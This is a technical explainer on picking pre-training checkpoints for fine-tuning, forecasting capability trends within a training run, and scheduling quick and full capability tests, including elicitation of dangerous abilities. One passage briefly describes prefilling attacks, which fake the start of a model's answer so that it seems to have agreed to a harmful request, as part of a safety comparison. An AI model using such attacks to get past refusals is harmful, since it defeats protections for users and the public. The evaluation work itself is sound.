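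Yano and colleagues tested the role of decay more directly. They pre-trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under several learning-rate schedules, then fine-tuned each model at a wide range of learning rates and kept its best result. In a second experiment, they added mid-training, an intermediate stage that uses more carefully chosen data. The table compares the model that never had decay with the best of those that did, in points of average benchmark score.

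| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |

The constant-rate model was behind in every row before fine-tuning and ahead in every row after it. The smallest gain could easily be noise, but the comparison put the constant rate at a disadvantage, because its single model competed with the best of at least six others. A developer with a warmup-stable-decay run should therefore consider the last checkpoint before the decay as well as the final one, and compare them after the same fine-tuning, because their scores before it are not comparable.

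The best starting point also depends on how the further training is done. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used OLMo-1B again to compare an abrupt switch to instruction data with two gentler methods. One moved gradually from the pre-training loss to the new one, and the other mixed in some pre-training text throughout. Both reduced the harm from overtraining, so a late checkpoint that looks fragile under ordinary fine-tuning may be usable with a different method.

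*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) offers more indirect support for the idea of growing fragility. It fine-tuned checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of a language model's pre-training, and tested whether small disturbances during fine-tuning led to a different solution. Longer pre-training did not consistently make fine-tuning more stable. However, the model had gone through its data about 100 times, so overfitting could explain this result.

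### Two checkpoints of OLMo 3

Wen and colleagues used their mode-hopping tests to choose two checkpoints from the pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3: one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on the tests, and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They then put both through the same post-training.

After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA's science questions and the later one 29.8%. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned both on 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tested them with prefilling attacks. In such an attack, someone writes the start of the model's answer so that it seems to have agreed to a harmful request, and the model must break off and refuse to resist the attack. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of the attacks and the later one 21%.

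If the two GPQA scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.1 points on the main set of 448 questions, or 4.7 on the hardest subset of 198, so a 6.5-point gap is suggestive at best. The 32-point gap in the safety test is much harder to attribute to chance, because its standard error would be about 6 points even with only 100 prompts.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of starting checkpoint can matter, especially for safety. It is weaker evidence that the mode-hopping tests can identify the better checkpoint, since the main comparison has only two checkpoints, from opposite extremes. If the tests had no predictive value and the two outcomes were independent, the favoured checkpoint would still do better on both a quarter of the time.

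Wen and colleagues then added a few checkpoints near these two and the final checkpoints from pre-training and mid-training. The checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens still generalised best, although further training improved performance on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data. To measure how well the tests predict post-training results, they would need to fine-tune perhaps a dozen checkpoints with a range of test scores and calculate the correlation.

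### Coverage and reliability

Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding its successful attempts, so a starting checkpoint needs to succeed at least occasionally on the problems it is supposed to learn. Its average success rate doesn't show this, but pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, can. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate and measures reliability. With a large k, the score measures coverage, the share of problems that the model can solve at all within k attempts. Two checkpoints can have the same reliability and very different coverage:

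| Checkpoint | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 60% | 20% | 40% | 98.6% |
| Later | 79% | 1% | 40% | 57.4% |

With 16 attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, the earlier checkpoint has a 97% chance of solving problem B at least once. The later one has a 15% chance, so it usually gets no successful example to learn from.

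In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found this pattern in robot policies, models that turn camera images into movements. They trained a separate policy for each of five simulated tasks, using 200 demonstrations per task, and a larger policy on 65 simulated household tasks. As k increased, the checkpoint with the best pass@k came earlier in training. Late in training, coverage declined while the average success rate levelled off or continued to rise.

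On one task, each checkpoint made 32 attempts from each of 500 starting positions. Late in training, the share of positions with no successes and the share with many successes both grew. The policy was becoming more reliable where it already did well and losing its occasional successes elsewhere.

The researchers then compared an earlier checkpoint with the final one from the same run. The earlier checkpoint had similar pass@1 but better coverage. It reached a higher success rate after the same amount of reinforcement learning, whether the method learned corrections to a fixed policy or updated the whole policy. It was also the better starting point for supervised fine-tuning on the household tasks.

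Another experiment suggests why. The researchers had each checkpoint make the same number of attempts, then trained a new policy for each checkpoint on the original demonstrations plus its successful attempts. On a threading task, the policy trained on the earlier checkpoint's successes had a pass@1 of 37.1%, compared with 32.1% for the policy trained on the later checkpoint's. On a mug-clearing task, the figures were 55.8% and 50.2%. Successes from many different starting positions are probably more useful for training than repeated successes from the same ones.

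Coverage alone is not enough to rank checkpoints. Sun and colleagues also tried much earlier checkpoints, which had even better coverage but lower pass@1. On some tasks, these could overtake the later ones with enough reinforcement learning, so the best choice depended on how much was planned. Coverage is most useful for deciding between checkpoints with similar pass@1.

Measuring coverage on a real robot takes too many attempts, so the researchers estimate it from held-out demonstrations. They sample many actions from the policy in each situation and measure how far each one is from the human's action. The errors of the closest samples indicate coverage, and those of the furthest indicate reliability. After rescaling both across the run's checkpoints so that 0 is the best value and 1 the worst, they choose the checkpoint with the lowest value of

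max(coverage score, reliability score)

For example, a checkpoint with scores of 0.3 and 0.3 would rank above one with 0.1 and 0.7. In a test with a real robot pushing a block, this rule selected the checkpoint from epoch 46 of 200, which beat the final one by 10 points on pass@1 and 20 on pass@5. But the test had only 20 starting positions, so the 20-point gap is a difference of four positions.

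These results may not carry over to language-model pre-training, because Sun and colleagues link the loss of coverage to overfitting, and they trained several of their policies for hundreds of passes over a small dataset. Supervised fine-tuning over several epochs, followed by reinforcement learning, is a closer parallel. Sun and colleagues cite language-model research in which pass@k with a large k predicted reinforcement learning results better than the fine-tuned model's ordinary score did.

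### Do scores before fine-tuning predict scores after it?

*No Second Run* (2026) reports unusually direct evidence from the full-scale pre-training run of a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The model's developers lightly fine-tuned 23 checkpoints on a 6.3-billion-token mixture of mathematics, science, code and instructions. They then compared each checkpoint's average score on 22 benchmarks before fine-tuning with its average on 13 others afterwards.

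The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.80 for 13 checkpoints from the first stage of pre-training and 0.44 for ten later ones. In the first group, the checkpoint at step 159,000 scored best before fine-tuning but third afterwards, while the one at step 210,000 rose from sixth to first.

The second figure is very uncertain. With ten checkpoints, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least that far from zero about a fifth of the time. That group's scores before fine-tuning spanned only 1.2 points, so a little noise could change their order. The developers fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed, so the ranking after fine-tuning is noisy too.

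In this run, how far into training a checkpoint was saved was a better guide to its performance after fine-tuning than its score beforehand. In both groups, the published rankings give a correlation of about 0.96 between a checkpoint's position in training and its rank after fine-tuning. Between steps 243,000 and 345,000, the scores before fine-tuning hardly rose, but the scores after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9. A developer who looked only at the scores before fine-tuning might have stopped training too soon.

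The run therefore shows no sign of overtraining, even though it continued to 11.5 trillion tokens before the context-extension stages. Its learning rate stayed constant up to that point, which fits the view that learning-rate decay is an important cause of overtraining. But the model is much larger than OLMo-1B, and its fine-tuning scores measured skills close to the fine-tuning data, where forgetting would be less visible.

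In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), which trained models on EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp), the latest checkpoint was a worse starting point for fine-tuning than an earlier one. Between epochs 29 and 49, one model's pre-training loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but its average accuracy on 23 tasks after fine-tuning also dropped, from 59.05% to 57.07%. The researchers picked epoch 29 because it had the highest average, so selection bias may account for some of the gap. But another model also lost about two points, with declines on 16 of the 23 tasks. If each task were equally likely to improve or decline, at least 16 declines would occur only about 5% of the time.

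Growing sensitivity to parameter changes can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also declined when the parameters stayed fixed. In linear probing, researchers freeze the pre-trained model and train only a simple classifier on its outputs. Between epochs 9 and 49, a third model's pre-training loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949, but its features became less useful for these tasks, and its linear probing accuracy dropped from 52.98% to 51.71%.

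The EEG models trained for up to 50 passes over their data while the learning rate fell to a very low value. The language model trained on mostly new text at a constant learning rate. Either difference could explain why late checkpoints were worse in one case and better in the other.

### A procedure for choosing

Since no single score is a dependable guide, the safest approach is to give several checkpoints a short version of the planned training:

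1. Fix the training method, the full budget and the deciding tests. Include tests of any old abilities that the model must keep.
2. Shortlist about five checkpoints with cheap tests. Include the final checkpoint, the last one before learning-rate decay, and any that do especially well on the target ability. If reinforcement learning comes next, measure pass@k with a large k too.
3. Fine-tune each one briefly on the same data for the same number of steps. Try the same few learning rates on each, and keep its best result.
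4. Repeat the trial for the two or three leaders with new random seeds and a larger budget.
5. Choose the one with the best average, and evaluate it on fresh questions to avoid selection bias.

Trying several learning rates is important because a single rate may suit one checkpoint better than another. A sharp checkpoint could lose at a high rate and win at a lower one. Repeated runs matter when the candidates are close. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two checkpoints with r runs each has a standard error of

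s√(2 / r)

With s at 0.5 points, that is 0.7 points for one run each and 0.4 for three.

The trial should also use the same kind of training as the final run. In *LaBraM at Scale*, 80 of 325 pairs of pre-trained models ranked in opposite orders under linear probing and full fine-tuning. Linear probing takes little enough compute to use for a shortlist, but it is a poor basis for the final choice.

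Trials like these need little compute compared with pre-training. The 23 light fine-tuning runs in *No Second Run* used about 230 billion tokens in total, or 2% of the 11.8 trillion used to pre-train the model. Fine-tuning a shortlist of five checkpoints would have used about half a percent, even with two passes over the data for each.

A short trial may still favour a checkpoint that learns quickly and then levels off. *No Second Run* proposes fitting a line to the scores at several points during fine-tuning:

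s(N) = b + k log₁₀(N / N₀)

Here N is the amount of fine-tuning data, N₀ is the amount at the first test, b is the score at that test, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. Suppose one checkpoint has b = 45 and k = 5, and another has b = 40 and k = 10. The first is ahead until N reaches ten times N₀, and the second is ahead after that. *No Second Run* used this method only to compare different models, so the method is untested for checkpoints from one run. If the fitted lines cross before the planned amount of data, the developer should extend both trials past the crossing point before choosing.

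## Can a capability trend across checkpoints be extrapolated?

A developer partway through a training run can predict how well the finished model will do a task by plotting the scores so far and extending the curve. This works reasonably well for some scores, but a smooth rise is very weak evidence of whether or when the scores will fall.

### Forecasts within a run and across model sizes

A forecast can be within a training run, from early checkpoints to later ones, or across model sizes, from small finished models to a larger one. Most research on scaling laws concerns forecasts across sizes. Scaling laws are formulas for how loss or performance changes with model size, data or computation.

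A forecast based on models of different sizes can correctly predict a finished model's ability but miss how that ability changed during training. In Singh and colleagues' Omniglot experiments, in-context learning rose and then faded during training, and deeper models didn't retain it any better. A researcher who tested only finished models of several depths could have correctly predicted that a deeper one would lack the ability, without learning that it had peaked earlier in training.

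A large model's existing mid-run checkpoints can be used in place of small finished models, but they look worse than finished models because they haven't had the full learning-rate decay. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a law for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. Decaying the learning rate reduced the squared error of the forecast by 98%. The law was recognisable without the decay, but much less precise.

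The amount of data per parameter also differs. Training a model with p parameters on d tokens takes roughly 6pd arithmetic operations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens so far has therefore used as much computation as a 1-billion-parameter model that has finished training on 700 billion. The large model has been trained on about 14 tokens per parameter and the small one on 700. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports that scaling became unreliable when runs had only five tokens per parameter.

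Checkpoints from one run also share starting parameters and data order, so anything unusual about the run affects them all. Forty of them therefore provide much less information than forty separate runs.

### From computation to loss to score

The usual forecast across sizes has two steps. The first predicts the loss L from the number of parameters p and training tokens d:

L(p, d) = E + A / p^α + B / d^β

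Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other constants determine how quickly the loss approaches it. Researchers estimate all five from small runs. The second step converts the loss into a task score y, often with a logistic curve:

y = b + a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀)))

The constant b is the score from guessing, a is the most the model can gain above it, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. For a task that improves as the loss falls, k is negative.

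Suppose b is 25%, a is 75%, k is −5 and L₀ is 2.5. A loss of 2.5 gives a score of 62.5%, and a loss of 2.45 gives 67.2%. A 2% error in the predicted loss therefore changes the predicted score by almost 5 percentage points.

The logistic curve also can't produce a rise followed by a fall, whatever constants are chosen. Its slope has the same sign everywhere, so if the loss keeps falling, the predicted score can only keep rising (or, with a positive k, keep falling).

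Some evidence supports predicting scores from loss. Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy on several tasks against loss and found that models with different architectures but the same training data followed a common curve. Mode-hopping is an exception, because neighbouring OLMo 3 checkpoints presumably had almost the same loss but very different arithmetic scores.

Evidence on the accuracy of the full two-step method is mixed. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a separate curve to each of 17 tasks, then used their average to predict CORE, a combined score for 22 tasks. The prediction of 0.3837 was close to the observed score of 0.3865. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that predicting scores directly from computation worked better than going through the loss.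 Although the two-step formulas often matched the data they were fitted to more closely, errors from the first step grew in the second.

Averages are easier to predict partly because prediction errors on different tasks cancel out. If the errors on 17 tasks are independent and of similar size, the error of their average is about a quarter of the error on a single task. But a 20-point drop on one of 22 equally weighted tasks would lower the average by only 0.9 points. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* also found that average error was predictable but individual tasks were much noisier, and that fitting a good scaling law took less computation for loss than for task error.

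### A curve that turns after the last test

A simple example shows how a good fit can lead to a bad forecast. Suppose that an ability at time t has the score

f(t) = (1 − exp(−t)) × exp(−t / 10)

The first factor describes learning and the second a slow loss. At t = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the scores are 0.37, 0.57, 0.67 and 0.71. Each gain is smaller than the one before, so the ability seems to be levelling off.

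A saturating curve through the last three points predicts a plateau at 0.73. Another, which starts at zero and fits all four points as closely as possible, is

g(t) = 0.761 × (1 − exp(−1.374t))

The fitted curve comes within half a point of every score used in the fit, with an R² of 0.999, and predicts a plateau at 0.76. The actual curve peaks at 0.72 when t = 2.4 and falls to 0.37 by t = 10.

More precise tests at the same four times would distinguish f from g, but they would not solve the underlying problem. Take the fitted curve g and divide it by 1 + (t / T)⁸, which leaves it almost unchanged at first and halves it at time T. Each choice of T gives a different future:

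| Curve | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 1.5 | t = 2 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual curve, f | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Saturating fit, g | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| g with a fall, T = 6 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| g with a fall, T = 10 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| g with a fall, T = 20 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

At t = 2, the curve with T = 6 differs from g by about 0.01 points. A test with 500 questions has a standard error of 2 points at that score, so it could not detect the difference. The early scores fit a complete collapse equally well, so the forecast of a plateau comes from the choice of formula.

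### Formulas that allow a turn

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proved that several earlier scaling formulas can only move in one direction, so they cannot describe double descent. Their alternative joins several power laws smoothly together:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × Πᵢ (1 + (x / dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is a measure such as error, x is the quantity that increases, such as training steps, and a is the limiting value. On a graph with logarithmic axes, c₀ sets the initial slope. Each break i has a position dᵢ, a change of slope cᵢ and a width fᵢ, and a smaller width means a sharper turn. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law plus a constant.

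On an existing set of benchmarks, this formula gave the best extrapolation on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. It also extrapolated double descent successfully when the data included points around the breaks.

It needs those points because a sharp break has almost no effect on the curve beforehand. Suppose a = 0, c₀ = 0.5, c₁ = −0.7 and f₁ = 0.1, so the error first falls and later rises. The extra factor raises the error by only 0.007% halfway to the break, 5% at the break, and 62% at twice that distance. Many values of d₁ and c₁ therefore fit the data from before the break equally well.

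Caballero and colleagues measured this limit on four-digit addition, where performance began to improve much faster at a training set size of about 415 examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only when their data included training sets of at least 720 examples, even though they averaged each point over more than 1,000 runs. In a simulation without noise, they still needed data up to 415 examples, almost exactly where the faster improvement begins.

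A developer with one large run is in a much weaker position. Four checkpoints can't determine a formula with one break, which has six constants, or one with two breaks, which has nine. Adding checkpoints before the turn makes the estimate of the early curve more precise but provides little information about the turn itself.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) offers an alternative to choosing a single best curve. A Bayesian method starts with assumptions about which curves are likely and updates them with the data to produce a range of predictions. This expresses uncertainty better, but until the data show signs of a turn, the predicted probability of a turn depends mainly on the starting assumptions.

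### How often do tasks follow a predictable trend?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a linear function of a transformed loss. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no clear trend, or stayed flat before a sudden improvement.

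The other 61% may still be possible to forecast. A sudden improvement can fit a logistic curve, for example, although the curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. The percentage also comes from one collection of tasks and models and describes changes across models, so it is not an estimate of how many abilities will rise and fall within a training run.

The trend for a single task can change with the experiment's setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used more answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend across a narrow range of losses but a clearer one across a wider range. Some of these differences may come from the choice of models, since one of the two datasets included checkpoints from as early as step 5,000.

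The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues (2025) found that switching the validation text from web pages to code reversed which of two training datasets looked better on a test of conversational question answering. Developers should therefore fix the validation text and task format before fitting a trend, and check that past models followed the same trend under those conditions.

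### How noise limits a forecast

Even a correct formula can't predict a fluctuating score exactly. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 30 tasks. They compared each forecast's relative error with the noise in the large model's scores over its last 30 checkpoints. The correlation was 0.65, so differences in noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in error between tasks.

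The noise also affects how to judge an accurate forecast. Four of the tasks had forecast errors of about 2% to 3% but different amounts of noise. If a score normally fluctuates by 3%, a forecast that comes within 2% may have been lucky. The same error on a steady benchmark is better evidence that the method works.

Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints of the small models reduced the prediction error on 20 of the 30 tasks. If averaging had no real effect and the tasks were independent, at least 20 improvements would occur about 5% of the time. The error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval, a programming test. These forecasts were for bits per byte, so a developer would still have to convert them into accuracy.

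Heineman and colleagues also tested whether small models could predict which training dataset would be better for a larger model. They measured decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order. Averaging checkpoint scores for both sizes raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%, a gain of about seven of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 datasets.

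A developer choosing a dataset has not yet trained the large models, so only averaging small-model scores can help with the decision. This averaging alone gave a gain of 1.8 points. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio also tended to have higher decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79.

Smoothing also helped with forecasts within a run. Researchers often compare two partly trained models to predict which will be better at the end of training. Heineman and colleagues predicted more of these rankings correctly from a moving average of scores than from a single checkpoint, at almost every stage of training. These rankings help researchers choose between runs, but two models can keep the same order while both lose an ability.

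### Newer forecasts

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts within a single run of OLMo 3 at 7 billion parameters. The forecasts used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. One was based on validation loss, another on the number of steps, and a third on proxy metrics, which measure how closely the model's token predictions follow an expert's written solution. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

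| Task | From proxy metrics | From loss | From training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
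| Mean | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Proxy metrics more than halved the average error, although they gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tasks. On HellaSwag, all three methods fitted the early checkpoints well, with an R² above 0.9, but two of them missed the final score by about 10 points. The results cover one model and mostly broad multiple-choice tests. The formula for extrapolating the proxy metrics is also monotonic, so it can't predict a later fall.

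Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network called NeuNeu instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on 144 pre-training runs, then gave it the first 20% of a new run and had it predict the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the logistic curves the true future loss.

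Broken scaling laws also received the true loss, but they did worse than logistic curves on six of the ten main benchmarks. A curve that can describe a turn therefore does not necessarily forecast better. Most of NeuNeu's advantage came from earlier accuracy scores, since a version without any loss data achieved about 90% of the full model's improvement over logistic curves.

NeuNeu can learn that certain patterns tend to precede a fall, but only if enough of its training runs contain them. A rare ability that fades for a new reason would still be hard to predict. The 10%–90% range NeuNeu gives with each forecast contained 77.6% of the actual scores, close to the intended 80%. That average could hide failures on the curves that matter most, the ones that turn. If 5% of curves turned and the range missed every score on them, it could still contain 77.6% of scores overall by containing 81.7%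 of the others.

Forecasts across sizes have a different difficulty when small models score near zero, because there is no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made tasks easier by giving models part of the solution or by mixing in a stronger model's predictions. They then fitted accuracy to both model scale C and the amount of help H:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) / (1 + exp(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

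In this formula, F is a minimum score, L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, and the β constants determine how much scale and help contribute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original task.

Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, researchers predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The average error on GSM8K was 10.2 points when they used one training run at most model sizes, and 3.3 points when they averaged over several runs.

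Hints might reveal an ability developing within a run before the ordinary score rises, but van Adrichem and colleagues tested forecasts across models, not checkpoints of one run. Their formula also assumes that accuracy never falls as scale increases, so it can model late improvement but not late loss.

### Stating a forecast that can fail

Forecasts are best supported for loss, followed by broad averages, provided that the training data and schedule stay the same. Even loss forecasts become less reliable further from the data. Lourie and colleagues made independent estimates of the same law for loss, each from 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged further out, because they implied very different values for the loss that would remain at unlimited scale.

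No method described here can reliably predict when the trend in a single narrow ability will reverse. The timing is hard to predict even for validation loss. In Min's experiments with repeated data, changes to data packing and regularisation moved the best stopping point from epoch 20 to 32 for one model and from 112 to 240 for another. An extrapolation to a 70-billion-parameter model put the near-best stopping point at about 214 epochs, but that model is over 40 times larger than any in the experiments, and Min treats the figure as illustrative. Predicting a reversal from earlier runs would require those runs to match the new one closely.

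A developer can set a realistic range by checking how similar forecasts turned out in the past. For each earlier run, they fit the same formula to the same early portion and record the error at the same later point. If the new run is comparable to n earlier ones, the chance that its error will fall between the smallest and largest past errors is

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

Nine earlier runs give an 80% range, and 19 give a 90% range. Several checkpoints from one run count as only one run. The calculation fails if the new run has a kind of decline that the earlier runs lacked.

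Before seeing the later scores, the developer should write down the forecast, the conditions it depends on, and a result that would refute it. For example, the developer might write, "If the data mixture and learning-rate schedule do not change, accuracy at 3 trillion tokens will be between 70% and 80%. Two consecutive tests below 70% before then would refute this forecast." The tests should have enough questions that the forecast is unlikely to fail by chance.

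The worked curve shows why intermediate checks are useful. The saturating fit predicts 74.9% at t = 3 and 75.8% at t = 4, but the actual scores are 70.4% and 65.8%. With a margin of 5 points either way, the forecast error is just within the margin at t = 3 and outside it at t = 4. With 500 questions, the gap at t = 4 is almost five standard errors, although the ability has fallen by less than 6 points from its peak.

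## How often should capabilities be tested during training?

Forecasts can't reliably show when an ability will appear or fade, so developers have to test for these changes. Testing every checkpoint thoroughly could take more computation than the training run, while testing only the finished model would miss most short-lived changes. A two-level schedule combines quick automatic tests of every saved checkpoint with less frequent full tests.

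Full tests include elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. Testers write careful prompts, give the model tools, allow many attempts and fine-tune it on similar tasks. A model that fails a task when simply asked may succeed with this help, and anyone who wanted to misuse the model could try the same methods.

### A schedule with two levels

Safety policies already include testing in stages. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) allowed for a simple multiple-choice test, followed by a thorough evaluation only if the model did well. This kind of screening is designed to detect high scores, but if abilities can come and go, the quick tests also have to detect sudden changes. Rises matter most for dangerous abilities, while falls matter most for useful abilities and for safety behaviours such as refusing harmful requests.

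A developer could organise the testing like this:

1. Save the parameters at a regular interval and run the quick tests on each copy. Record the answer to every question and the probability of the correct answer.
2. Compare each score with the average of the few checkpoints before it. If the change exceeds a limit set in advance, repeat the comparison with new questions.
3. If the change is still there, test the neighbouring checkpoints to find out how long it lasted, and give the most unusual one a full test.
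4. Run full tests at fixed intervals even without an alarm, because the quick tests can miss an ability that appears only with elicitation.
5. Keep the checkpoints, so that researchers can trace a late discovery back to its origin.

Finding when an ability appeared is quick if it appeared once and stayed. Researchers test the checkpoint halfway between one that lacks the ability and one that has it, then repeat this in whichever half contains the change. With 300 checkpoints, they need at most nine tests. If the ability comes and goes, the same search still finds two neighbouring checkpoints that differ, but they may not mark its first appearance. For example, if there are eight checkpoints and only 2, 6, 7 and 8 have the ability, a search between the first and the last would test checkpoints 4, 6 and 5, place the change between 5 and 6, and miss the first appearance at checkpoint 2. To find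 the first appearance, researchers have to test all the earlier checkpoints, which is practical only with the quick tests.

### How far apart should the checkpoints be?

Language models change fastest at the start of training, so it makes sense to double the step count from each early checkpoint to the next. Doubling for the whole run would leave no tests between its midpoint and its end. A simple solution is to double until the next gap would exceed a chosen fixed interval, then use that interval for the rest of the run. The Pythia schedule follows this rule almost exactly.

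In the earlier example, a 6-trillion-token run needed 300 checkpoints to guarantee two tests inside any episode lasting 0.04 trillion tokens. That is about one checkpoint every three hours if the run lasts five weeks. At 4 million tokens per step, these checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart. Saving checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096 adds only 13 more. A developer who cares only about dangerous abilities could skip those 13, since a language model can do very little so early in training.

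It also helps to save a checkpoint just before each planned change, such as a new data mixture, the start of learning-rate decay or the start of reinforcement learning, so that researchers have a baseline if behaviour then changes. In reinforcement learning, a short run can change behaviour a great deal, so it is better to space tests by equal numbers of steps than by tokens. Equal step intervals would have spaced the tests about evenly along the curve of rising and falling quality in Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs.

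### What each level costs

Suppose the quick tests consist of 20 sets of 500 questions, and each question and answer together take 1,000 tokens. That is 10 million tokens per checkpoint, or 3 billion for 300 checkpoints. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so the tests would take as much computation as training on 1 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the run. Generating text uses processors less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, the tests would take only about 0.2% of the run's processor time.

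Full tests take far more computation. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic considered what a model could do with additional post-training worth up to 1% of its total training cost. If each full test used 1% of the training run's computation, testing all 300 checkpoints would take three times as much computation as the run, and five tests would take 5% as much.

| Level | When | Number in the example | Computation, as a share of training |
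|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tests | Every regular checkpoint | 300 | About 0.2% in total |
| Full tests | Every fifth of the run | 5 | About 5% in total |
| Extra full tests | After a confirmed alarm or before a new use | Varies | About 1% each |

Storage is a minor expense by comparison. For a 32-billion-parameter model, 300 copies of the parameters take about 19 terabytes. Adding the optimiser's statistics to one copy in ten, so that training can restart from it, brings the total to about 31 terabytes, or roughly $600 a month at the price assumed earlier. But any stored copy could be stolen, and an old checkpoint may have a dangerous ability that the finished model lacks. The archive therefore needs the same security as the finished model.

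Staff time may be the scarcest resource for full tests. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, but they show that it can be hard to test well and still meet a tight deadline. This is a reason not to run full tests often, but it applies less to quick tests, which need little staff attention once they are running.

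### False alarms

A developer who runs 20 tests on each of 300 checkpoints makes 6,000 comparisons, and some will look alarming by chance. Suppose each comparison has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer is looking for drops in score. The table shows what to expect from four alarm rules.

| Alarm rule | False alarms expected | Chance of detecting a 5-point fall | Chance of detecting a 10-point fall |
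|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of more than 4 points | 137 | 69% | 99.9% |
| Fall of more than 6 points | 8 | 31% | 98% |
| Fall of more than 8 points | 0.2 | 7% | 84% |
| More than 4 points, then again with new questions | 3 | 48% | 99.7% |

The rule with a retest does better than the 6-point limit in every column, giving fewer false alarms and detecting more of the real falls, but it requires about 137 extra quick comparisons. If each of the three false alarms led to a full test, those tests would together add about 3% to the run's computation.

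These figures assume the errors in the two comparisons are independent. Retesting with new questions corrects for an unlucky choice of questions but not for checkpoint noise, because it compares the same checkpoint with the same neighbours. If much of the variation is checkpoint noise, more than three false alarms will survive the retest. Requiring the fall to last for several checkpoints would remove many of these false alarms, but it would also remove the short episodes that the dense schedule is meant to find. A developer can use that stricter rule only for broad benchmarks and let a single large, repeatable change trigger an alarm on tests of dangerous abilities.

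### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through a training run. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, and the company planned to track it through measures such as the loss on a test set. The policy also called for testing every three months, since fine-tuning methods and tools can improve a model's abilities without a new pre-training run. For more dangerous models, the company suggested it might test at every doubling of effective compute.

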